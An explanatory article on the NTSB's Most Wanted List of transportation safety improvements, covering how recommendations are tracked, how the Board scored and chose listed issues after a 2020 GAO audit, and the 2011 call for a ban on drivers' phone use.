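# The NTSB Most Wanted List and whether advocacy gets safety recommendations adopted

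## The NTSB and the list it kept from 1990 to 2023

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the U.S. government agency that investigates transportation accidents and recommends ways to prevent similar ones. It covers every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. It cannot write regulations or order anyone to follow its advice. From 1990 to 2023 it published a Most Wanted List of the safety improvements it most wanted others to make, and it promoted the list through publicity, meetings, testimony and support for legislation, which it calls advocacy. Recipients eventually carry out most NTSB recommendations, so the question is how much difference the list and the advocacy made.

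### An agency that can only recommend

Congress set up the NTSB in 1967 as an independent agency within the new Department of Transportation. But the department regulates the transportation system and runs parts of it, so an honest investigation may well find fault with the department itself. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 moved the NTSB out of the department. According to the NTSB's *2023 Annual Report to Congress*, Congress reasoned that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent from any other agency". The NTSB dates its full independence from April 1, 1975.

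Five members head the agency. The president nominates each for a five-year term, subject to Senate confirmation. One member serves three years as chair, which requires a separate confirmation. The investigators work in offices divided by mode of transport. The members must vote on every accident report, study and recommendation before the agency can publish it, according to *National Transportation Safety Board* (2020), an audit the Government Accountability Office (GAO) carried out for Congress.

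A safety recommendation asks a named organization, the recipient, to take a specific action. The NTSB picks the organization it thinks is best able to act. The recipient is often a federal regulator such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but it can also be a state, a manufacturer, an operator, a labor union or a trade association.

### From an accident to a closed recommendation

On September 4, 2022, a de Havilland DHC-3 Otter seaplane pitched down abruptly in cruise and hit the water in Mutiny Bay, Washington. The pilot and all nine passengers died. Investigators traced the crash to a missing lock ring in the mechanism that adjusts the airplane's horizontal stabilizer, the tail surface that helps control pitch. Without the ring, a clamp nut had unscrewed in flight and the mechanism had separated. The NTSB's report, dated September 29, 2023, included eight new recommendations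 to the FAA, the Canadian regulator Transport Canada, and the manufacturer, then called Viking Air and now De Havilland Aircraft of Canada.

A new recommendation starts with the status "Open—Await Response". The NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* asks recipients to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the recommendation is urgent, describing what they have done or plan to do and by when. Staff evaluate the reply, the Board members approve the evaluation, and the NTSB writes back with a new status. While the status begins with "open", the NTSB expects an update at every significant milestone and at least once a year.

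The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page describes three changes that De Havilland Canada made. The company rewrote its maintenance manual to require mechanics to replace the lock ring whenever they repair or take apart the mechanism. It also warned all operators about an unapproved moisture seal that could make the parts harder to assemble correctly, and gave mechanics clearer steps for assembly and inspection. The NTSB closed the three matching recommendations, A-23-6 to A-23-8, as satisfied on April 15, 2026. That was two and a half years after the report, in a case where the company could do the work by revising its own manual and writing to its customers.

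Section 1135 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to respond formally in writing to each NTSB recommendation to the department within 90 days of receiving it. The Secretary must state an intention to adopt the recommendation in full, adopt it in part or refuse it, with a proposed timetable for any adoption and detailed reasons for any refusal. The NTSB must make both the recommendation and the response public, and since a 2024 amendment it must do so in a free online database. The Secretary also reports to Congress every year on airline recommendations that the department has refused or not yet finished. The law does not require the Secretary to adopt any recommendation, only to respond and explain any refusal. Section 1135 places no duty on manufacturers, states or trade associations, which reply because the NTSB asks them to.

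The NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines the verdicts that the Board can reach along the way.

| Status | When the NTSB assigns it |
|---|---|
| Open—Await Response | Automatically, on issue |
| Open—Response Received | The recipient has replied, but the Board members have not yet approved the staff's evaluation |
| Open—Acceptable Response | The planned action would comply once complete |
| Open—Acceptable Alternate Response | A different plan would meet the same objective |
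| Open—Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees, offers an alternative that the Board rejects, or moves too slowly |
| Closed—Acceptable Action | The recipient did what the NTSB asked |
| Closed—Acceptable Alternate Action | The recipient met the objective another way |
| Closed—Exceeds Recommended Action | The recipient did more than the NTSB envisioned |
| Closed—Unacceptable Action | The recipient disagrees and further argument looks pointless, or the time goal has passed |
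| Closed—Unacceptable Action/No Response Received | The recipient never replied |
| Closed—Reconsidered | The recipient persuaded the Board to drop the request, had already complied, or was the wrong addressee |
| Closed—No Longer Applicable | Events have overtaken the recommendation |
| Closed—Superseded | A newer recommendation replaces it |

The NTSB groups "Acceptable Action", "Acceptable Alternate Action" and "Exceeds Recommended Action" as closed, acceptable in its statistics. A recommendation counts as adopted in NTSB records if it has one of those three statuses. The two "Unacceptable Action" statuses count as closed, unacceptable, and the remaining closures count as neither.

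Each verdict applies to the wording of one recommendation, which may be much narrower than the hazard behind it. In 2018 the NTSB asked the FAA to require cockpit voice recorders that keep the last 25 hours of sound instead of the last two, because crews and airlines kept recording over the evidence. It made one recommendation for newly built airplanes and another for those already flying. The FAA issued a rule for new aircraft in February 2026, which the NTSB presents as a success in its *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*. The recommendation on existing aircraft was "superseded" when the NTSB replaced it with a new request in 2024. The FAA has not yet issued that requirement, which it earlier estimated could affect about 13,500 airplanes.

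The NTSB's internal guidance sets a goal of three to five years for completing a recommendation, and six to ten for those that need state legislation or similar action. If a recipient could have met the goal and did not, the NTSB is supposed to close the recommendation with an "unacceptable" rating. In practice, the Board can wait much longer. After American Airlines Flight 587 lost its tail over New York in 2001 and 265 people died, the NTSB asked the FAA in 2004 to tighten design standards for how airliners respond to the rudder. The FAA published its final rule in November 2022, and the NTSB lists that recommendation among its successes too.

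By its 2023 annual report, the NTSB had issued more than 15,400 recommendations to over 2,470 recipients. It had closed more than 12,900 of them, and recipients had carried out the recommended action in 82 percent of those. About 1,200 are open at any given time, meaning that the NTSB is still waiting for satisfactory action. Subtracting the closed recommendations from the total leaves about 2,500, roughly twice the usual number open. The 12,900 probably leaves out recommendations that were reconsidered, superseded or no longer applicable. If so, the 82 percent covers only recommendations that recipients clearly accepted or rejected, and the share of all recommendations carried out is lower.

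### The first list and its turnover

Twelve hundred open requests are too many for an agency to publicize. The Board adopted its first Most Wanted List in September 1990 to pick out the most important ones. It modeled the list on the FBI's list of fugitives, according to News21's 2010 article *"Most Wanted" List Serves as Bully Pulpit*. NTSB officials told GAO they chose the name partly to attract the media.

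The NTSB's *Original "Most Wanted" list of Transportation Safety Improvements* had 18 issues. Some were narrow engineering matters, such as brake wear limits on large airliners or adjustable upper anchorages for seat belts. Others were as broad as "Human Fatigue and Hours-of-Work" or "Fishing Vessel Safety". The NTSB's *Most Wanted List Archive*, a page from the list's final year, gets the 1990 edition slightly wrong by including mandatory seat belt laws and omitting the identification of substance abuse among pilots. A record of changes that the NTSB kept until October 2008 shows that the Board didn't add seat belt laws until July 1991, when it also dropped the pilot issue. The archive's entries for 1990 and 1991 are identical, so someone seems to have copied the second list into the first year.

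The Board revised the list every year and removed issues when it judged that recipients had done enough. In May 1998 it removed ten at once, which the NTSB (1998) announced as "safety victories". Some issues later returned. Truck safety and fishing vessel safety both left in May 1998; truck safety was back by May 2000, combined with bus safety, and fishing vessel safety returned in 2021. Positive train control, a system that stops a train automatically before a collision, came off in October 2008 and reappeared in 2013. The NTSB acknowledged in May 2002 that four of the twelve issue areas had been on the list since 1990: recreational boating, runway incursions (aircraft or vehicles on a runway where they should not be), positive train control and operator fatigue.

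### The 2003 review

Ellen Engleman became chairman in 2003. At her first meeting, in May, the Board put off adopting a new list, and the NTSB announced a 30-day review of whether its advocacy programs were effective. The trade newsletter Defense Daily put the worry more bluntly in *"Most Wanted" list of safety improvements to be part of overall examination*, writing that the annual exercise "may have devolved into a pro forma ritual of debatable effectiveness".

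Engleman had dealt with the list as head of a Transportation Department agency responsible for pipeline safety. Pipelines had been on the list for 12 years, and by her account her agency got them off in less than a year "because we put our mind to it". In a July 2003 interview for AIN's *Washington Report*, an aviation news column, she called the list's evolution confusing and asked whether it was a list of recommendations, of safety goals or of topics. The distinction matters because a recommendation has a recipient and a status, so anyone can check whether it has been met, while a topic such as "human fatigue" has neither.

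The review changed how the Board managed the list more than what was on it. In August, the NTSB (2003) told staff to schedule list meetings to suit the sessions of Congress and the state legislatures, to track how promptly recipients replied, and to write a work plan for each issue area. In November, the Board split the list in two, with one meeting for federal issues and another for state and industry issues. The NTSB also began to rate progress by color: red for an unacceptable response, yellow for an acceptable one that was moving slowly, and green for one on schedule.

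Joint teams of NTSB and agency staff also started working through open recommendations, and Engleman (2003), in *The Chairman's Corner*, credited the new focus with 113 closures since April. That figure is weak evidence that the review had worked, because it covers all recommendations, listed or not, and does not separate acceptable closures from unacceptable ones. Two years later the lists held 56 recommendations: 47 for federal bodies, including 21 for the FAA, and nine for the states (NTSB, 2005).

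### Ten issue areas, then longer cycles

In March 2011, the Board voted unanimously to rebuild the list, which still held 56 recommendations, many of which had been on it for years. *NTSB streamlines its Most Wanted List* (2011), an article in the workplace safety trade magazine ISHN, describes the new rules, which limited the list to ten issue areas, replaced the separate federal and state lists with a single one, and required a written vote by the members each year. Chairman Deborah Hersman liked that the Board could now change the whole list every year. The first edition under these rules came out that June, with headings such as "Address human fatigue" and "Improve runway safety".

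This settled Engleman's question in favor of topics. The NTSB's *Most Wanted List* page stated that specific recommendations were no longer on the list, though associated ones would illustrate what each issue area called for. By February 2019, the NTSB (2019) counted 267 open recommendations under the shorter list's ten issue areas, nearly five times the number listed in 2011 and more than a fifth of all its open recommendations. The agency responded by singling out 46 of them, later known as the Focused 46, that it said recipients could and should carry out within two years.

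In 2017 the NTSB moved from an annual list to a two-year one, to give its advocacy staff, their partners and the recipients more time to make progress. On April 6, 2021, the Board approved the last list, which covered 2021 and 2022. During 2022 it extended that list by a year and approved a three-year cycle for future lists, again to allow more time, according to the NTSB's *Making the Most Wanted List*. It never issued a three-year list. On December 14, 2023, the NTSB (2023) announced that the program would close at the end of the year, saying that it could advocate more nimbly without a formal list.

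According to the archive page, the program highlighted 422 safety improvements. The page's entries for all editions add up to exactly 422, so an issue that stayed on the list for ten editions counts ten times. Runway safety accounts for 22 of the 422 entries.

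## How the Board chose what to list

Some issues stayed on the list for a decade or more, and others never reached it. Outsiders could see the Board's choices but little of its reasoning, and in 2018 Congress asked for an explanation. Senators John Thune and Bill Nelson, the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had introduced a bill to renew the NTSB's funding. The committee's *Bipartisan NTSB Reauthorization Aims to Modernize and Enhance Transparency* presented the new reporting duty as a way to tell the public more about how the agency ranks and selects recommendations.

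The *National Transportation Safety Board Reauthorization Act* of October 2018 required the NTSB to publish its method for choosing what to list, no later than its next list. The agency had to describe how it accounted for the risk behind each recommendation, how much the recommended action would reduce that risk over time, how feasible the reduction was, whether there were other ways to achieve it, and whom it consulted. GAO then had 15 months to examine the method. Under two companion provisions, now in the U.S. Code's *Reports, studies, and retrospective reviews* and the section after it, the NTSB must review all its open recommendations at least every five years, whether or not they are on the list, and its investigation reports must explain the basis of nearly every new recommendation.

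By the time the law passed, the NTSB had already written a methodology report and was reviewing it for release in February 2019. Officials told GAO they had no time to show how the report answered each of Congress's points. GAO's March 2020 audit is therefore the fuller account of how the NTSB chose the 2019–2020 list. The auditors interviewed Board members and staff and read the members' memos about the draft.

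### Fifteen proposals

An internal Board order governed the program and called for a list of five to ten issues. Staff were to weigh the size of the risk, the potential safety benefit, the timing, and the chance that advocacy would bring about change. They were also supposed to start afresh in each cycle, regardless of the previous list.

The NTSB's communications office ran the process. It met with the leaders of the four offices that investigate accidents (aviation, highway, marine, and a combined office for railroads, pipelines and hazardous materials) and of the Office of Research and Engineering, which supports all four. For earlier lists, it had consulted them by email. It asked each office to propose three issues and to consider six criteria, four of which senior staff later used for scoring.

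| Criterion | What staff were to consider | Weight in the later scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Potential risk | Accidents, deaths and injuries to expect if nothing changes | 4 |
| Likelihood of success | The chance of closing the open recommendations within two years | 2 |
| External support | How far outside organizations back adoption | 2 |
| Recommendations | Open recommendations related to the issue | 1 |
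| Data | NTSB or industry figures on deaths, injuries and known benefits | Not scored |
| Trends | Safety problems that recur across several accidents | Not scored |

The only compulsory criterion was that an issue have an open recommendation. The offices used the other five as they saw fit, partly because they had very different evidence. The aviation office investigates more than 1,300 accidents and incidents a year and keeps a database of every civil aviation accident since 1962, so it started from trends in its own data. The marine office investigated only about 50 accidents in 2019. The Coast Guard records about 5,000 a year, but the marine office can search those records only by requesting specific queries, so it relied on causes that recurred in its own investigations, such as fatigue and distraction.

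The offices also disagreed, perhaps without noticing, about what the list was for. Highway staff looked for issues where listing could produce measurable results within two years. Marine staff picked the issues where they had had the most trouble getting recipients to act, because they thought the Board members' involvement would help most there. The railroad and pipeline office proposed positive train control, the automatic braking system, because it too was looking for long-standing problems on which there had been little progress. The highway staff's approach favors recommendations that are close to adoption, while the other two offices' approach favors those that are stuck.

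After merging overlapping proposals, such as separate ones on alcohol and drugs, the offices sent 15 issues forward.

### A score out of 45

Directors, deputy directors and other senior staff then met to score the 15. They gave each issue between 1 and 5 points on each of the four scored criteria, multiplied the points by the weights, and added up the results:

*Total = (4 × potential risk) + (2 × likelihood of success) + (2 × external support) + (1 × number of open recommendations)*

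The lowest possible total is 9 and the highest is 45. Staff intended to send the Board every issue that scored at least 30.

GAO worked through the example of crash-resistant fuel systems for helicopters, which are meant to prevent fatal fires after survivable crashes. The group scored the issue 2 for risk, 2 for likelihood of success, 3 for external support and 4 for open recommendations. The weighted total was 8 + 4 + 6 + 4 = 22, well short of the threshold. A risk score of 4 would have raised the total to exactly 30.

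The directors gave risk the largest weight because the agency's goal is to reduce deaths. But likelihood of success and external support together were worth up to 20 points, the same as risk. An issue with the top risk score could pass with 2s on everything else, and one with a risk score of 2 could still pass if it had strong external support and seemed likely to succeed. An issue with the lowest risk score could not pass, because perfect marks elsewhere would bring it only to 29 points.

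These totals look more precise than they were. The group set each score by consensus and generally deferred to the office that knew the subject, which would often have been the office that had proposed the issue. It also left accident data and trends out of the scoring, reasoning that the other four criteria needed more internal expertise. Figures on deaths and injuries could therefore affect the totals only through the group's judgment of risk.

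### Staff cut the list and the Board rebuilt it

Nine of the 15 issues reached 30 points, and the communications office dropped three of them. It dropped "Distractions" because the issue had been on every list since 2013 and officials thought the agency had advocated enough on it. It dropped weather because Congress had already acted on several of the recommendations. Pedestrian safety had passed two rounds, but it turned out not to meet the one compulsory criterion, having open recommendations, because the NTSB had delayed the study that was going to produce them.

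Staff then brought back an issue that had scored too low. The group had voted on "survival factors" first, and aviation staff argued that its score understated the risk compared with later issues. People who score a series of items do often change their standards as they go, but the staff corrected only this one score, after seeing the result, when they could have scored all 15 issues again.

With some further changes to the surviving issues, this produced a draft of eight. Staff gave each issue a title that they hoped would attract media attention. They searched the roughly 1,200 open recommendations for all that fit each title only after that, and found 22 on speeding alone. Congress had asked how the NTSB prioritized and selected recommendations, but in practice the agency selected topics and then attached all the recommendations that fit.

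The communications office sent the Board a draft list of eight issues, which was within the range the Board order allowed, with a note that a shorter list would leave more resources for each issue and a better chance of closing recommendations. But the chairman, Robert Sumwalt, and two other members wanted ten, partly because they worried about how the public would see a list with fewer. Sumwalt also told GAO that a longer list could create more opportunities for effective advocacy. Ten issues suited a five-member Board because each member generally promoted two, but neither public perception nor the chance for more advocacy was a reason to think that a particular ninth or tenth danger deserved a place.

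All five members proposed changes. Three objected to listing locator beacons, which they did not consider a "top safety improvement". This was the draft's new name for "survival factors", which staff had just saved from exclusion. Two members wanted to remove speeding, in part because the country might lack the will to deal with it. Two others asked staff to combine alcohol and drugs, which the draft listed separately.

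Crash-resistant fuel systems, the issue that had scored 22, came back because one member asked for it. The NTSB had recently finished investigating a high-profile helicopter accident in which the fuel system was not crash-resistant and a fire followed the impact. The issue returned under a broader heading, "Strengthen occupant protection", which two members had proposed. The accident may have been good evidence that the original risk score of 2 was too low, but nobody appears to have rescored the issue.

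Staff accepted many of the members' suggestions but not all. Speeding stayed, and weather did not return even though one member had suggested it. Staff put "Eliminate distractions" back on the list and added occupant protection, fatigue, and the safe shipment of hazardous materials. Those four additions would have expanded the draft from eight issues to 12, but the Board approved ten, so two headings must have been dropped. They were probably locator beacons and one of the two on impairment, which became a single heading, "End alcohol and other drug impairment". The ten issues covered 268 recommendations by GAO's count, while the NTSB announced 267.

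Staff, and then the Board, overrode the scoring threshold both to add issues that missed it and to drop issues that met it, so the scores decided less of the list than the formula alone would have. This is not necessarily a fault, because Congress gave the Board's members the job of exercising judgment, and a rough score agreed in a meeting is a poor substitute for that. But the overrides mean that readers can't treat the final list as a ranking.

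### Deaths and costs

NTSB officials wanted the list to reach travelers and industries across all modes of transport, so it did not rank dangers by the number of people they kill. About 95 percent of U.S. transportation deaths in 2018 happened on the roads, and the officials told GAO that a list based on loss of life would include only highway issues. They also thought that issues affecting several modes would attract more attention. The scoring made it easier for issues in less deadly modes to get on the list, because the highest risk score is only five times the lowest, while road deaths outnumber all other transportation deaths by about 19 to 1.

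Even within a single mode of transportation, the number of deaths did not determine what the Board listed. Flying magazine reported in *NTSB Unveils Most Wanted Transportation Safety List* that the 2019 list had dropped loss of control in flight, one of the leading causes of death in aviation. The NTSB was shifting from raising awareness to pressing the industry to carry out specific recommendations.

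There is a reasonable case for this, because an agency with a small advocacy staff should care about how many deaths its next speech or meeting could prevent, which may have little to do with how many deaths a problem causes. Staff might make better use of a month by pushing for a fishing vessel rule that one regulator could issue than by running another campaign about speeding. But to make that argument properly, the NTSB would have needed to estimate how many deaths each recommendation could prevent and what it would cost.

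Congress had asked how much each recommendation would reduce risk over time, but the NTSB did not estimate this. Officials said that an estimate would require a cost-benefit analysis, which the NTSB does not carry out because it believes that the recipient of a recommendation is in the best position to judge what a reduction in risk is worth. The scoring formula has no term for cost, so an expensive fix could lose points only if staff thought that its price made success less likely or discouraged outside supporters.

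Leaving the analysis to recipients can also stall a recommendation. The NTSB had long wanted the FAA to require cockpit image recorders, which film the instruments and controls. According to the slides for the NTSB's *2021–2022 MWL Board Meeting*, the FAA said it had not started a rule partly because a cost-benefit analysis would be difficult. By then, the NTSB had rated three of its four recommendations on the subject "unacceptable." An NTSB estimate of the benefits would have given the two agencies something specific to argue about, though it would not have bound the FAA.

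### Choosing issues that were likely to succeed

The likelihood-of-success criterion makes it hard to tell whether the list worked. Suppose that, without the list, recipients would carry out half of the promising recommendations within two years and a fifth of the others. If the NTSB listed all the promising ones and no others, recipients would carry out 50 percent of listed recommendations and 20 percent of unlisted ones in that time, even if the list had no effect.

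The bias could also run the other way. Marine and railroad staff deliberately proposed issues that were hard to resolve, and a list of those could look like a failure even if it helped. Because the 2019–2020 list mixed the two kinds, simply comparing listed and unlisted recommendations could overstate or understate its effect.

The 30-point threshold might have offered a better test. Issues that score 29 and 31 should be much alike, so a later difference between them would be evidence of the list's effect. But 15 issues is a very small sample, and the NTSB moved several of them across the threshold by hand.

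The problem is worst for the Focused 46, a subset of the 268 listed recommendations that the NTSB picked out for the same two years. Officials told GAO that they meant to highlight the most actionable ones. The agency chose these recommendations individually, which corrected part of the weakness in the main process, but it chose them explicitly because it thought recipients could finish the work in time. A high completion rate would therefore mainly show that the NTSB could identify recommendations that recipients were already likely to complete.

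The 46 "actionable" recommendations were not all easy to adopt, however. When the NTSB announced the list, it said that 20 of them (43 percent) sought new regulation, compared with about a third of all the listed recommendations. The 46 also included lowering the blood alcohol limit for drivers to .05 percent or less, which is up to state legislatures. Officials told GAO that they would not expect all 50 states to adopt any one recommendation within a two-year cycle. They said they would count action by a single state as a success for their advocacy, so advocacy could succeed by that standard while the recommendation stayed open.

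### GAO's findings and the 2021 list

GAO compared the process with its own framework for risk-based decisions and found that the NTSB had met all seven requirements for the design phase. It criticized how the NTSB then documented and explained its choices. The auditors could not tell from the documents alone why the offices had proposed those 15 issues or why eight went to the Board, so they had to ask the people involved. The NTSB had told the public why each issue was dangerous, but not why it was "ripe for action" within the next two years, which was supposed to be the point of the list.

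GAO recommended that staff fully document their evaluations of possible issues and that the NTSB publish its reasons for selecting issues. It did not recommend that the NTSB analyze costs, rank issues by deaths, or stop overriding the scores. In a letter of March 3, 2020, quoted in Transport Topics' *GAO's Recommendations on NTSB's 'Most Wanted List' Prompt Action*, Sumwalt accepted both recommendations and called transparency one of the agency's core values.

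For the next list, the NTSB replaced the six criteria with four. "Level of validation" required an open recommendation backed by NTSB findings or outside evidence. "Level of action" depended on whether recipients had done too little, replied unsatisfactorily or taken too long. "Level of risk and consequence" covered the size of the problem, its chance of recurring and the harm it would cause. The last criterion was the potential benefit of focused NTSB advocacy, either because the matter was urgent or because the agency's "unique voice" could help advance it.

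The likelihood of closing recommendations within two years was no longer a separate criterion, and a poor record now counted in favor of listing an issue. For the 2019 list, for example, staff had tried to drop distractions because the agency had already done enough advocacy. But for the 2021 list, the highway office proposed "Eliminate distracted driving" and told the Board that the annual toll of more than 3,000 deaths had not fallen in a decade. The pipeline office made a similar case for leak detection and automatic shutoff valves, on which the NTSB had issued its first recommendations 50 years earlier. If anything, the new criteria would tend to make the list look less effective than it was, because they favored issues on which recipients had been slow to act.

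The NTSB also gave up comparing issues numerically across modes of transportation. Each office ranked its own issues with what the agency called a qualitative tool, and no one had to rank issues from different offices against each other. The resulting list had one place for passenger and fishing vessels and one for impaired driving. According to figures staff showed the Board, fishing vessel accidents kill about 40 people a year and alcohol-impaired drivers kill more than 10,000.

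The Board discussed the 2021 list in public before adopting it, and each office director presented proposals against the four criteria. This was a clear improvement on 2019, when the members had exchanged memos in private. The staff proposed ten issues. The Board also adopted ten, but its final list combined two marine proposals, on fire detection and on fishing vessels, and added "Improve rail worker safety". The NTSB slides include a case for every staff proposal but none for rail worker safety.

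GAO later marked both of its recommendations as implemented. For the first, it cited a revised Board order of April 2022 that requires staff to give the Board a written justification and the scoring worksheets for every issue they propose. The Board had adopted its last list by then, so it never used the new rule to choose one. For the second recommendation, GAO relied on the recording of the 2021 meeting and a new web page about the method.

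## Publicity aimed at drivers and companies

After the Board approved a list, its staff publicized it. The NTSB had chosen the list's name partly to attract reporters, and for the 2019–2020 edition it held an online press conference and published material on the danger behind each issue. According to GAO, the communications office also wrote a plan for the whole program, covering social media and other channels, and an advocacy plan for each issue area with its own messages and tactics.

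Each of the five Board members was the lead advocate for about two issues and promoted them in interviews and speeches. Officials from three of the five offices that proposed issues told GAO that the members' support was a key benefit of getting an issue listed. Board members are presidential appointees, so reporters and trade associations are probably more willing to make time for them than for staff investigators.

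The NTSB's *Advocating for the MWL* explains that staff chose an audience for each issue and then a way to reach it. They held roundtables with industry and other safety groups, drafted testimony where an issue needed legislation, and used social media and public events to reach everyone else. On its 2011 list page, under the heading "Are You At Risk", the NTSB told travelers that it had recommended child restraints for infants on aircraft since the late 1970s. The rules let children under two fly on an adult's lap.

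Attention could lead to action on that problem in three ways. A parent who read the page could buy the child a seat and bring a restraint. An airline could sell seats for infants cheaply or require restraints on its own flights. Or the FAA could end the exemption after enough passengers complained to it and to Congress. Only the rule change would do what the NTSB had asked, but parents and airlines could protect some children much sooner.

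The NTSB had little evidence of how well any of this worked. A Board order required the communications office to set intended outcomes, such as measurable changes in awareness, but GAO's audit includes no such measurements. Officials told the auditors that success could be anything from greater public awareness to a partial step toward carrying out a recommendation, which is a lenient standard. On its advocacy page, the NTSB credits the program with helping to bring about booster seat laws, crash-resistant helicopter fuel tanks and many other changes, but it doesn't estimate how much it contributed.

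GAO asked 20 organizations what they thought of the list. Twelve said it helped them keep up with safety issues. Four advocacy groups and industry associations said that listed issues generally got more media and public attention, which they could use in their own campaigns. But none of the ten recipients of recommendations in the sample said that the list had influenced their actions. One explained that a recommendation's presence on the list added no urgency, and recipients were already working with the NTSB outside the program to close recommendations. The sample was small and not random, and a federal agency has reason to deny that publicity influences it. Even so, the answers suggest that the list helped the NTSB's allies more than it persuaded recipients to act.

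### What makes a safety problem news

The political scientists Roger Cobb and David Primo studied how airline crashes change policy. *Plane Crashes and Public Policy*, the first chapter of their book *The Plane Truth* (2003), opens with the week of July 14, 1996. Motor vehicle accidents killed 842 people in the United States that week and received no national media coverage. TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York the same week, killing 230 people, and became the top story of the year. Cobb and Primo also cite a study by the aviation expert Arnold Barnett, who found that the New York Times gave plane crashes 8,000 times as much coverage per death as cancer in 1988–89.

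Cobb and Primo describe a crash as a "triggering event" that draws attention to airline safety. News stories spread that attention, the public comes to see a major problem, and politicians respond with proposals. They have good reason to, because they get credit for promoting safety while the airlines, and eventually their customers, pay for it. A few days after the TWA crash, 83 percent of regular fliers said in a CBS News poll that airlines and government should spend more on safety even if tickets cost more.

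Coverage also follows a pattern, starting with the damage and the victims, then moving to the cause and finally to official responses such as hearings and new rules. Reporters want a simple story about individual people, with a strong symbol. Most major stories last only a few weeks, and statistics showing that a problem is getting worse are not usually enough to keep reporters interested.

Cobb and Primo do not think this is a good way to set priorities. One crash may reveal very little about how safe flying is in general, and the search for a single cause can divert money and effort from measures that would save more lives.

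Their argument is about crashes, but it suggests why the NTSB wanted a list and why it was hard to get attention with one. The agency often publishes its recommendations more than a year after an accident, when most reporters have moved on. A list with a name borrowed from the FBI gave reporters a simple story and a symbol, and the NTSB could publish it without waiting for another crash. But the list lacked novelty. Impaired driving and fatigue kill people one or two at a time every day, and a list that names them again is close to the kind of statistical story that reporters drop.

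### The 2011 call for a phone ban

On August 5, 2010, a 19-year-old pickup driver ran into the back of a truck-tractor that had slowed for a work zone near Gray Summit, Missouri. A school bus then hit the pickup, and a second school bus hit the first. The collisions killed two people and injured 38. The NTSB found that the pickup driver was short of sleep and had sent and received 11 text messages in the 11 minutes before the crash.

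On December 13, 2011, the Board voted unanimously to ask every state and the District of Columbia to ban all drivers from using portable electronic devices, except in an emergency or when the device is designed to help with driving. It asked them to support the bans with visible enforcement and information campaigns. It also asked two trade associations, one for the wireless industry and one for consumer electronics, to encourage features that disable a device within the driver's reach while the vehicle is moving.

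The ban would cover hands-free calls, although the pickup driver had been texting. The NTSB had linked hands-free calling to a 2004 crash in Alexandria, Virginia, in which a motorcoach driver on a call hit a stone bridge and 11 students were hurt. In a statement attached to the Gray Summit report, Chairman Deborah Hersman said that most studies had found that both handheld and hands-free phones distract drivers. She acknowledged that Virginia Tech's research on commercial drivers had not found this.

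The announcement worked very well as publicity. Hersman's line "No call, no text, no update, is worth a human life" appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *Cellphone use while driving can kill, NTSB says, urging full ban* (2011), MPR News' *NTSB recommends ban on driver cell phone use* (2011) and the ABA Journal's *NTSB Seeks Ban on Cellphone Talking, Texting While Driving*. Two trade outlets, Claims Journal (2011) and Heavy Duty Trucking (2011), reported a call for the "first-ever nationwide ban" in almost identical sentences. That phrase made requests to 51 separate governments sound like a single decision. The news also reached company lawyers. In *New NTSB Recommendations and FMCSA Regulations Warrant Reconsideration of Employer Cell Phone* (2011), the law firm Faegre Drinker advised all employers to consider stricter phone policies, though this does not show that any employer took the advice.

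The people who would have to act were less enthusiastic. Minnesota's governor, Mark Dayton, told MPR News that a ban would improve safety but he would have to find out whether the public would accept it. Barbara Harsha, director of the Governors Highway Safety Association, told ABC News she thought a recommendation from a body of the NTSB's stature would make a difference, but only over time and with technology that stops drivers from using their phones (Khan and Stark, 2011, *NTSB Recommends Banning Texting, Cell Phones While Driving*). About a week later, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood declined to support the ban, although he had campaigned hard against distracted driving. He said that hands-free calling was "not the big problem in America", according to TTNews' *DOT Won't Back Total Cellphone Ban*.

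When the NTSB made its recommendation, about 35 states banned texting while driving, 30 banned phone use by novice drivers and 10 banned hand-held phones for all drivers, according to CNN figures that St. Louis Public Radio repeated. No state banned all phone use by all drivers. Many more states have since banned hand-held phones, but none appears to have gone as far as the NTSB asked. The recommendation was still open in 2019, when it was one of 12 listed under "Eliminate distractions". The NTSB may have helped some of the narrower laws pass, but most states had banned texting while driving before it made this recommendation.

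More awareness probably would not have changed many drivers' habits, because nearly all drivers already recognized the danger. In a survey by AAA Mid-Atlantic that Hersman cited, 99 percent of drivers agreed that texting at the wheel threatens others, and 21 percent admitted to having done it recently. Drivers also had little to fear from existing state laws. The Missouri State Highway Patrol had issued only 120 citations for texting in two years.

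Hersman's statement also suggests why voters did not press for the ban. The NTSB had already made almost 20 recommendations against device use by pilots, train crews, bus drivers and others, and she wrote that they had met little opposition because people did not want their own pilot or bus driver distracted. By 2011, 19 states and the District of Columbia had banned phone use by school bus drivers. Those rules protected voters by restricting other people, but the 2011 ban would have restricted voters themselves. Robert Sumwalt, then a member of the Board, expected it to be "unpopular with many".

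### Why the truck and bus regulator stopped at hand-held phones

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates trucks and buses that cross state lines. In the fall of 2011 the NTSB asked it to ban both hand-held and hands-free phones for commercial drivers. The request followed a 2010 crash near Munfordville, Kentucky, in which a truck driver distracted by his phone crossed a highway median and hit a van, killing 11 people. But FMCSA had already proposed its own phone rule in December 2010 and was about to finish it. The final rule, explained in the Federal Register's *Drivers of CMVs* (2011), bans only hand-held phones.

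FMCSA relied mainly on two studies of commercial drivers. They compared how often a "safety-critical event", such as a crash, a near-crash or an unintended lane departure, happened during a particular activity and at other times. In the later study, the odds of such an event were 3.7 times as high when drivers reached for a phone and 3.5 times as high when they dialed. Talking on a hand-held phone made no significant difference (odds ratio 0.9), and talking hands-free was associated with lower odds (0.7). The agency concluded that the danger came from looking away from the road. So the rule lets drivers make a call by touching a single button on a phone within easy reach, but prohibits them from picking up the phone or dialing.

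The figures for talking on the phone may understate its risk. Fred Mannering, a Purdue University engineer, argued against a ban and complained to ABC News that government studies ignored whether people use their phones in heavy traffic or on an empty road. His point could also support a ban, because if truckers mostly make calls when the road is quiet, they will have fewer near-crashes while talking even if talking distracts them. FMCSA acknowledged that some simulator studies had found conversation risky, but it did not think the evidence was strong enough to ban hands-free calls.

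The rule was also cheap to comply with and fairly popular. FMCSA received nearly 300 comments, most of them supportive, and estimated that a driver could buy a compliant phone for as little as $29.99. A few commenters, including the bus operator First Group America, wanted hands-free phones banned too, as did FMCSA's advisory committee.

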